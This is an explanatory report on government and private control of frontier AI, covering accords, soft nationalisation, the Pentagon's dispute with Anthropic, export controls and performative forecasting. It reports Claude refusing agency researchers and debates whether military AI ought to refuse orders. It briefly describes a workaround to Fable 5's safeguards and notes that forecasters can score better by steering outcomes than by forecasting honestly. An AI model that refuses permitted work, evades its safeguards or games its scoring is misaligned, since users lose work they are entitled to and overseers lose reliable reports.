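Rivals would have less reason to sabotage a project that they had a share in. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) examines the benefits, drawbacks and best design of such a project. But if the project succeeded, it could be hard to contain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it, if AI then improved fast enough. The founding countries would therefore have to agree on how to share control of the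 project before they knew how powerful it would become.

### Liberty and the dangers of dispersal

Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that the risks are real and still opposes central control. In *All Watched Over*, he recalls that there were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and that the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. He writes that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He wants developers to invest in safeguards and to look for evidence about both the risks and how well the safeguards work. He thinks pursuing perfect safety would fail and would deprive people of liberty.

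He opposes a monopoly on intelligence, even one held by a well-meaning AI, because a model's good character cannot replace a democratic process. He credits America's 250 years of success to checks and balances rather than to good presidents. He also doubts that a temporary concentration of power would lead to a decentralised future, because violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

This is a strong objection to open-ended emergency powers. It is weaker in the case of a black ball, because Barak's examples come from a society that survived to reconsider. If a government waited for hindsight about an engineered pandemic, its society might not survive long enough to use it.

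Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an early version of the liberty argument in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail, or backfire by concentrating power in the few organisations with full access. He argued that their monopoly would become more dangerous as AI became more powerful. He preferred to regulate how people use AI instead.

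Concentrated power might also change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others of roughly equal power, who can criticise them, refuse to deal with them or stop them. The leaders of a project that became more powerful than everyone else would no longer feel those pressures, and the project would attract people who wanted that kind of power. Even if its leaders stayed kind, everyone else would be at their mercy. Having two or three leading projects could restore some of the pressure if they didn't collude. Letting many companies adapt and sell one project's models would help less, because the project could still cut them all off.

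Konwinski objects that secrecy makes AI less safe. He sees safety as error correction, and points to medicine, aviation and engineering, which improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI could cause catastrophes, he argues, more of the best researchers should be able to study it, not only those a few companies admit. He also cites the early internet, which in his account stayed open because of choices by people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, even though large firms had strong incentives to close it.

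The attacks that Anthropic published in July support Konwinski's view, since other cryptographers could check them before anyone relied on HAWK. The December findings fit it less well, because full publication could have helped attackers before defenders were ready. Medicine and aviation combine open discussion of mistakes with strict licensing, so a researcher can read a crash report without being licensed to fly the plane. AI could work similarly if independent researchers had supervised access to frontier models and could publish what they found, after a delay where necessary.

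Spreading AI widely has dangers of its own. Nuclear deterrence has to restrain only nine governments, each with territory and people to lose. Deterring thousands of groups with comparable weapons would be much harder, and some of them would have nothing to lose. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that holds them back can still release them later.

Central control can also be irreversible, because a bad world government might never allow experiments with alternatives, as Bostrom warns. A cautious policy would therefore avoid both unlimited release and permanent concentration of control. It would restrict particular AI abilities, such as designing pathogens, and each restriction would expire unless officials showed that the danger remained.

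Some defenders of concentration would keep the number of powerful AI systems small but divide control of them, for instance by having a legislature vote on their goals. That would preserve the security benefits of having few systems. However, the president's officials would probably run the systems, and the legislature would need some way to make those officials carry out its decisions.

### Restraint without a single controller

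Six companies already share some safety commitments while remaining rivals. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. At a meeting in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord doesn't bind developers in China.

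Three international proposals appeared in November 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework backed by independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

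Shared alerts could help even without enforcement, since a developer that learns of a new kind of attack usually wants to block it. They wouldn't stop a developer or government that expected to gain from breaking the rules. That would require the parties to detect violations and respond to them. Guterres's independent oversight comes closest to meeting this requirement, but countries would still have to agree on what inspectors could see and what would happen to a country that refused them.

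Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially with China as a member. Its inspectors could check large data centres and the use of advanced chips without owning any models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research into building some of the checks into the chips. Negotiations might take too long to avert the danger. Bostrom notes that decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. The United States and China would also have to consent to inspections, and neither has signed even the Paris Call.

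## How governments gain control of private AI developers

A government can gain control of frontier AI without starting a central project, by leaving private developers in business and gradually taking over some of their decisions. Researchers call this soft nationalisation. The steps in this table generally give the government more power from top to bottom, though it can skip steps or take several at once.

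| Step | What the government gains | Main levers in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of training runs, test results and accidents | New laws; the Defense Production Act's power to demand information |
| Early access | Time to test a model before the public gets it | Voluntary agreements; conditions in federal contracts |
| A say over release | Power to delay a model or choose its first users | Export controls; informal pressure |
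| Priority in using capacity | First call on models, chips or data centres | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Classified work | Models and staff that serve secret purposes | Contracts and security clearances; excluding suppliers that refuse |
| Ownership | A share of profits, votes or full command | Purchase, bailout or a new law |

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president demand information from industry and make companies fill defence orders before other work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the power to demand information to make developers report their largest training runs, those above 10²⁶ calculations, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew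 the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

The government could probably use priority orders to get access to an existing model ahead of other customers. It is less clear whether the government could make a developer produce something new, such as a version of Claude with its refusals trained out. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), a former engineer at a frontier developer, notes that the law is unclear on this even for ventilators and masks. AI is a harder case because officials can't specify exactly what a training run should produce.

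Export controls can restrict access to technology inside the United States, because American law can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person lives in the country. In practice, the controls can cut off Americans too, as happened with Anthropic's models in June.

Just Security argues that the president would need a statute to create a general licensing system for new AI models, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to require approval without one. Congress could try to classify AI research, as it did with nuclear weapons research, but a ban on publishing would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech.

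Taking ownership of a developer faces the highest legal barriers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to keep them running during a strike, because Congress hadn't authorised it. Even if Congress authorised a takeover, the government would have to compensate the owners. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round. The United States spends roughly that much on its armed forces in a year.

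### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude widely, including on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and refused to let a supplier dictate how it operated. In late February, it gave Anthropic until Friday at 5:01 p.m. to agree. According to Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the Pentagon threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would either invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had ever received.

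Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth demanded that every military contractor cut commercial ties with the company (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day.

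Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also pointed out that the Pentagon's two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company.

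The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Lin's case involved a law that requires a bad motive by the supplier. The appeals court applied a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which it read as requiring only that the Pentagon's concern be reasonable. The Pentagon had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and it feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

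The September ruling allows much less than Hegseth had demanded. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still buy it. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

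The Pentagon never got an unrestricted Claude from Anthropic. Procurement mostly lets a government take its business elsewhere, which works well when another developer is willing to take the contract. But the ruling may influence how developers build their models. If a model's refusals can make its developer a supply-chain risk, developers could lose defence business by training military AI to refuse some orders, even though such refusals might prevent a coup. A model that refused only unlawful orders might be acceptable, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but somebody would still have to decide which orders were unlawful.

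### The June order and the restriction of Fable 5

In February the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's limits on Claude were too strict, but by June the Commerce Department was worried that the limits on a newer Anthropic model were too weak.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China, and he signed a softer version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)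 reports that the signed order allowed up to 30 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. Participation is voluntary for developers, and under one clause, nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

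Ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter reached Anthropic on 12 June and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

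ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Amazon researchers had discovered the workaround. Anthropic added a filter that blocked it in most cases but also flagged some harmless requests. On 26 June the department let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised the government wider early access to models that could affect national security and more information about misuse. It also agreed to work with officials on standards for future models.

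Anthropic got its model back after 18 days, but the government kept some new influence. The government also gained influence over OpenAI. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that there were about 20 partners, all approved by the White House, with no public list and no way to apply. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

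A developer can have good reason to accept such a request even though the law doesn't require it to. Let c be the cost of complying, L the loss if the government retaliates, and p the chance that it will. Complying makes financial sense when

pL > c

If a delay costs $50 million and a ban would cost $1 billion, a developer should comply if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 5%. After 12 June, every American developer had reason to raise its estimate of that chance.

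Critics on both the right and the left therefore call the programme licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns of political favouritism. For example, it says officials could secretly choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October.

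### The September commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September, gives the government much less power than the Fable 5 restriction did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, besides outside audits and board oversight, each company promised to monitor what its models can do, keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways, and have an internal team check that these measures work.

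Trump called the document "morally binding". Mascellino reports that it creates no new legal requirements, although it says that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. It may still have some legal force, since the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. But Cato also finds that the document doesn't specify when the government may intervene, on what grounds or with which tools. That uncertainty caused most of the trouble in June.

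Besides the deadlines for auditors and board committees, officials and companies agreed on 3 December that each company would have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so it was too soon to judge compliance. The auditors will report to company boards, and the accord gives the government no legal right to see their findings.

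Federal guidance on accidents is also voluntary. In October three agencies published ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, including how to report such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance applies even if nobody attacked the agent. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants reporting to be mandatory, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

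### What pushes a government to take more control

A dangerous capability had the clearest effect on government policy in 2026. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and within about two months the administration went from opposing AI regulation to restricting a model by letter. Officials can act without a disaster. They acted on Fable 5 because of a demonstration that, according to Anthropic, exposed only minor, already known flaws.

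Governments also want more control when they can no longer see what developers are doing. The best models may run inside a company for months before the public sees them, and tests of new agents can go wrong before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to address either problem. Reporting duties and early access therefore appeal even to officials who don't want to run an AI company.

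The more the Pentagon relied on Claude, the more it worried that Claude would refuse an order. But it had other suppliers, and it chose to replace Anthropic rather than commandeer its model. If Anthropic had been far ahead of other developers, replacing it would have meant using worse AI, and commandeering the model under the Defense Production Act would have looked more attractive. A long lead could therefore make state control more likely, which is a reason to doubt that a private developer could use such a lead to overpower a government.

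A breakthrough by a rival country could push a government toward controlling AI developers or away from it. It might persuade the US government to combine American developers' compute or require security clearances for more of their work. So far, though, fear of China has mostly helped opponents of control. Trump gave it as his reason for abandoning the May draft.

### What holds a government back

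In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard imagines how coercion could defeat its own purpose. The government forces a developer to retrain its model against the wishes of its staff. A few important researchers leave, and the rest work more slowly. Investors worry that the government will seize what they paid for, so the company struggles to pay for the compute it has already ordered. The government rescues it with loan guarantees and takes board seats in return. By then customers are leaving, and the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

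The story is plausible for staff, who can easily find work at a rival, but less convincing for investors, at least when the coercion is mild. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, three months after the Pentagon tried to cut it off from every military contractor, and its latest funding round had made it one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Investors may have expected it to win in court, and they might react differently to a government that could force it to retrain its models.

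Staff departures would also help less if the government pressed every American developer at once, because staff would have to move abroad or leave frontier work to escape the pressure. The government did roughly this in June, when OpenAI accepted limits soon after Anthropic did.

Customers have more alternatives. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep a copy of an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Open-weight models also limit what a restriction can achieve. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes they are less than a year behind the leading models and concludes that a ban can only gain time. On that reasoning, the government can justify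 a short delay but not permanent control.

### How China steers its developers

China shows how much a state can control AI developers without owning them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on content. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in effect gives the government a say over release. To pass under technical guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. American developers had no comparable public standard in 2026.

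The state can also influence companies from inside. Communist Party committees operate in many private firms, and government investors sometimes take very small stakes with special rights. In 2021 one such investor took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. Companies also know that they risk retaliation if they offend officials. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

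Beijing also has influence over compute. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government also gives public funds and cheap computing to firms that follow its priorities.

American officials have used some similar methods, such as informal requests and the threat of losing business. The biggest difference is that an American company can openly resist and stay in business, which a Chinese developer could hardly expect to do. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued it twice and won one of the cases.

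Even so, China hasn't put frontier AI under a single developer. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others compete, and they publish many of their models' weights. The 2023 rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China. Beijing therefore has strong control over the developers but much less over their open-weight models abroad.

### Thierer's case against government control

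Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) on 8 June, four days before the Fable 5 order. He opposes both outright government ownership and softer forms of control such as government shareholdings. He argues that markets show which ideas work because many firms can try different ones and fail. If the state co-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and their choices would become political. He also expects government control to damage free speech and national competitiveness. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes or general regulations.

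The Pentagon dispute supports his worry about speech. Judge Lin found that officials used a national security power to make an example of Anthropic, which had criticised them. If the government had also owned part of Anthropic's rivals, it would have had another reason to do so.

But private control also poses a problem for democracy. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether a country is really sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a president. Froman also worries that the public might lose its own sovereignty to a government that used AI without limits.

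The strongest reply to Thierer is that a government can still intervene after rejecting formal control. An administration that opposed AI regulation, and had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, restricted Fable 5 without published standards. Congress could instead pass a law that defines when the government may block a model, requires it to disclose its reasons and lets the company challenge them in court. The Center for American Progress recommends this, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

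Thierer could accept much of that, because such a law might count as the kind of general regulation he prefers. His argument is most convincing against government ownership, which gives officials a financial stake in which company wins. It is weaker against a 30-day review, which leaves developers free to compete on everything else. He could fairly reply that a legal power to block models would be permanent, while the Fable 5 restriction lasted less than three weeks. Much would depend on whether courts could act fast enough. Judge Lin took six months to reach her final ruling, and a frontier model may be out of date by then.

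### Ratchet or pendulum

State control does not always increase. Biden's reporting duties ended in January 2025, and in May 2026 industry lobbying helped to cut the proposed review period by two-thirds. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks. Judge Lin struck down one designation of Anthropic, and the September accord left the companies largely to police themselves.

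Yet the reversals in the summer of 2026 were incomplete. Anthropic got Fable 5 back by promising more early access, and OpenAI got its broad launch only after officials agreed to it. At the start of 2025 an American developer could release a frontier model without asking anyone in Washington, but by the summer of 2026 that would have been risky. The government had gained early access to models and an informal say over their release. Priority orders remained a threat, and no developer had been nationalized.

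This evidence covers less than two years and mostly one administration, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend. Congress hasn't put the review programme into law, so a new president could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order. Governments have also given up far more control than this. The United States took over its railways in December 1917 and its telephone system the following summer, and had returned both to their owners by March 1920. The end of the First World War had removed the main reason for that control. The reason for reviewing AI models will be harder to remove, because it returns whenever a developer trains a more dangerous model.

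## How a public forecast can cause or prevent what it predicts

Developers, investors and officials act partly on what they expect to happen, so publishing a forecast of central control can make that outcome more or less likely. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect ruined economic forecasting, because any forecast with enough reach and authority would change what people did and would therefore be wrong. But a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction, and two papers published in 1954 showed when this is possible.

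### Forecasts that stay accurate after publication

Let q be the published probability of central control by some date, and let f(q) be the actual probability once people have read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is still accurate after publication if

q = f(q)

Mathematicians call such a value of q a fixed point. If publishing 30% leads people to act in ways that make the true chance 38%, then 30% isn't a fixed point. Publishing 38% instead may also be inaccurate, since people will react to that number too.

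Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can alter events. They studied a market in which suppliers read a price forecast and change their plans, which changes the price. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied how an election forecast may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (an underdog effect). Both papers contain proofs that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

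Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use a graph to show why at least one forecast must be accurate if f is continuous. The horizontal axis is the forecast, q, and the vertical axis is the resulting probability, f(q), both from 0 to 1. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where f(q) = q. Because a probability can't be below 0 or above 1, the curve for f starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. A continuous curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0 and at most 0 when q = 1, so it must equal 0 for some q between 0 and 1, inclusive.

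This proves that an accurate forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this requires knowing f, including how far people will believe the forecast. The existence result also has limits. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) was more optimistic, maintaining in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists.

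### Reactions that raise or lower the chance

Suppose that belief in central control makes it more likely, and that

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

In a hypothetical example, central control of advanced AI would have a 20% chance if everyone thought it had none, and each 10 percentage points in the published forecast would add 6 points to that chance. The only accurate forecast would be 50%, because 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%. Belief in the forecast would have raised the chance from 20% to 50%.

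Now suppose instead that people who expect central control work to prevent it, and that

f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

The chance of central control would be 0.8 if nobody expected it, and every 10 percentage points added to the forecast lowers that chance by 6 points. The accurate forecast is again 0.5, but this time belief has lowered the chance from 0.8.

A forecaster who says 50% is therefore exactly right in both worlds. A good record doesn't show that forecasts were harmless, and readers can't tell from the number alone whether the forecaster helped cause the outcome or prevent it. To find out, they would have to know what would have happened if people had believed something else, which is the test Biggs proposes for self-fulfilling prophecies.

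Forecasters who don't know f might still reach the accurate number by trial and error. Suppose that they begin with the chance that would hold if nobody expected central control, publish it, estimate the new chance once people have reacted, and publish that:

| Forecast | Belief raises the chance | Belief lowers the chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.61 |
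| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Fifth | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If believing a forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, successive forecasts rise gradually, and each looks slightly too low in hindsight. If believing it makes the outcome less likely, successive forecasts are alternately too high and too low. Steadily rising forecasts could therefore mean that forecasters are learning about an existing danger, or that their earlier forecasts are adding to it.

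The accurate forecast depends on how much people believe it. If people in the self-fulfilling example act on only half the published number, f becomes 0.2 + 0.3q, and the accurate forecast drops from 0.5 to about 0.29. This illustrates Palacio-Vera's point about credibility. It also makes forecasting AI harder, since nobody knows how much weight a chief executive or a minister gives to such numbers.

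Self-fulfilling beliefs also magnify the effects of other influences on the outcome. Suppose a new law directly cuts the chance of central control by 10 percentage points, whatever people believe. In the self-fulfilling example, f becomes 0.1 + 0.6q and the accurate forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because people who expect less central control do less to bring it about. In the self-defeating example, the same law lowers the forecast only to about 0.44, because people who expect less central control resist it less. So if forecasts of central control are self-fulfilling, they can help cause it, but they also make policies against it more effective.

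### Tipping points

Some reactions allow more than one accurate forecast. Suppose that f is 0.1 for every forecast below 0.4, is 0.9 for every forecast above 0.6, and rises in a straight line in between. In that middle range, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds four percentage points to the real chance. The fixed points are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would each be accurate if everyone believed them, but only 0.1 and 0.9 are stable. If forecasters start at 0.45, the reaction lowers the chance to 0.3, and publishing 0.3 lowers it to 0.1, where it stays. If they start at 0.55, the chance rises to 0.7 and then to 0.9. The 0.5 forecast is a tipping point because any small error pushes later forecasts further from it. Opening forecasts that differ by 10 percentage points therefore lead to actual chances that differ by 80.

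In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) build the same feature into a smooth curve, f, which gives the real chance of a bank run for each forecast a newspaper might publish. Merton made this situation famous. The accurate forecasts in their example are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with the tipping point at 0.6. They also note that if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1, there is only one fixed point. For a forecast to tip the world from one outcome to another, raising it by one percentage point has to raise the real chance by more than one point over at least part of the range.

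Whether f is that steep depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera divides them into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers, because each wants to withdraw if the others will, while drivers choosing between two roads are hermits. When almost everyone is a tracker, expectations determine the outcome, and a forecaster whom everyone believes can be right about something nobody could have predicted in private. When there are enough hermits and people correct only part of each mistake, behaviour settles at the same level whatever the forecast was.

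Developers who race because they expect their rivals to race help make that forecast come true. Citizens who expect central control and organise against it may help prevent it. Nobody has measured how these two effects balance out for AI, so a tipping point is only a possibility, though one worth taking seriously.

### Why inevitability and self-fulfilment conflict

If central control were strictly inevitable, f would equal 1 whatever forecast was published. The only accurate forecast would be a probability of 1, and publishing it would not change the outcome.

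Central control is not inevitable if f rises. In the self-fulfilling example, the chance of central control is 0.2 if nobody expects it and 0.8 if everybody is sure of it, so even a unanimously certain public would be wrong one time in five. If forecasts bring central control about, it was not inevitable when people made them, so a critic who calls claims of inevitability self-fulfilling must also hold that they are false.

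People who believe central control is inevitable can still have reasons to publish forecasts of it. A forecast might help people prepare, or change when central control arrives or who ends up holding it, even if it couldn't change whether it arrives. An outcome can also become inevitable. Beliefs about central control could lead governments to start a central project that nobody could later undo. But in that case central control would have been avoidable earlier, when the forecasts were still influencing what governments did.

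The reverse inference is weaker. A flat, high line shows only that forecasts make no difference, which could have an explanation other than inevitability, such as nobody reading them. Even if f is 0.95 for every q, a treaty between the main AI powers might still lower the whole line to 0.3. Critics of inevitability therefore don't need to show that forecasts matter.

A harder problem is that a system with a tipping point can look like one whose outcome is inevitable. In the three-point example, once people believe 0.9, the chance is 0.9, and it stays there when forecasters revise their numbers by a few points. Observers would see a high, steady and correct forecast, just as they would if f were flat at 0.9. They would not see the other stable point, at 0.1, because nobody would be acting on the beliefs that sustain it. Telling a tipping point from a flat f would require a large shift in expectations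 that was not caused by a change in the facts, and such shifts are rare.

### What happens when forecasters keep updating

Computer scientists have taken up this problem because many of their models change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They study what happens when a forecaster fits a model to data, uses it, collects new data after people have reacted, and fits the model again. They call a model performatively stable if refitting it on the data it has produced would leave it unchanged. They prove that refitting leads to a single stable model from any starting point if

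ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The penalty for errors has a curvature of at least γ, so a high γ means that the penalty rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting. A high β means that a shift in the data strongly changes the direction in which the penalty pushes the model. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero over repeated refits if εβ/γ is below 1.

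For a single probability, let y be 1 if central control happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the penalty be (y − q)². Then β and γ both equal 2 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition is that this slope must be below 1. It is 0.6 in both columns of the table above, and each forecast is 60% as far from 0.5 as the one before.

If the condition doesn't hold, updating may never settle. For example, if f(q) = 1 − q, a forecaster who starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. Updating can still settle when the slope is steeper, as in the tipping example, but where it settles then depends on the starting forecast.

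A reaction that jumps is worse, because there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a government always prevents central control if the published chance is 50% or more, but otherwise does nothing, and central control always follows. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case with this structure, in which successive forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around this problem by adding a random element to the forecasts. Here, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49% or 51%. Central control would then happen half the time, matching the average forecast of 50%, and the forecasts would pass any check that treated 49% and 51% as nearly the same.

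Such a forecast is accurate in a technical sense but nearly useless. Central control would happen every time the forecaster published 49% and never when they published 51%. Perdomo proves that algorithms can efficiently find well-calibrated random forecasts no matter how people react, but shows that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

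Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the evidence such a forecast produces never gives a reason to change it. They say a forecaster can improve either by learning, which means predicting the present world more accurately, or by steering, which means pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict.

Steering the outcome can improve a forecaster's score even when it makes the forecast dishonest. In the self-fulfilling example, f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, with the penalty (y − q)², a forecaster who publishes the accurate 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Publishing 1 makes the real chance 0.8, so the penalty is 0 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.2. Publishing 0 makes the real chance 0.2 and gives the same average penalty. The honest forecast therefore has the highest expected penalty of any forecast, while the two best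 forecasts, 0 and 1, are each wrong by 20 percentage points.

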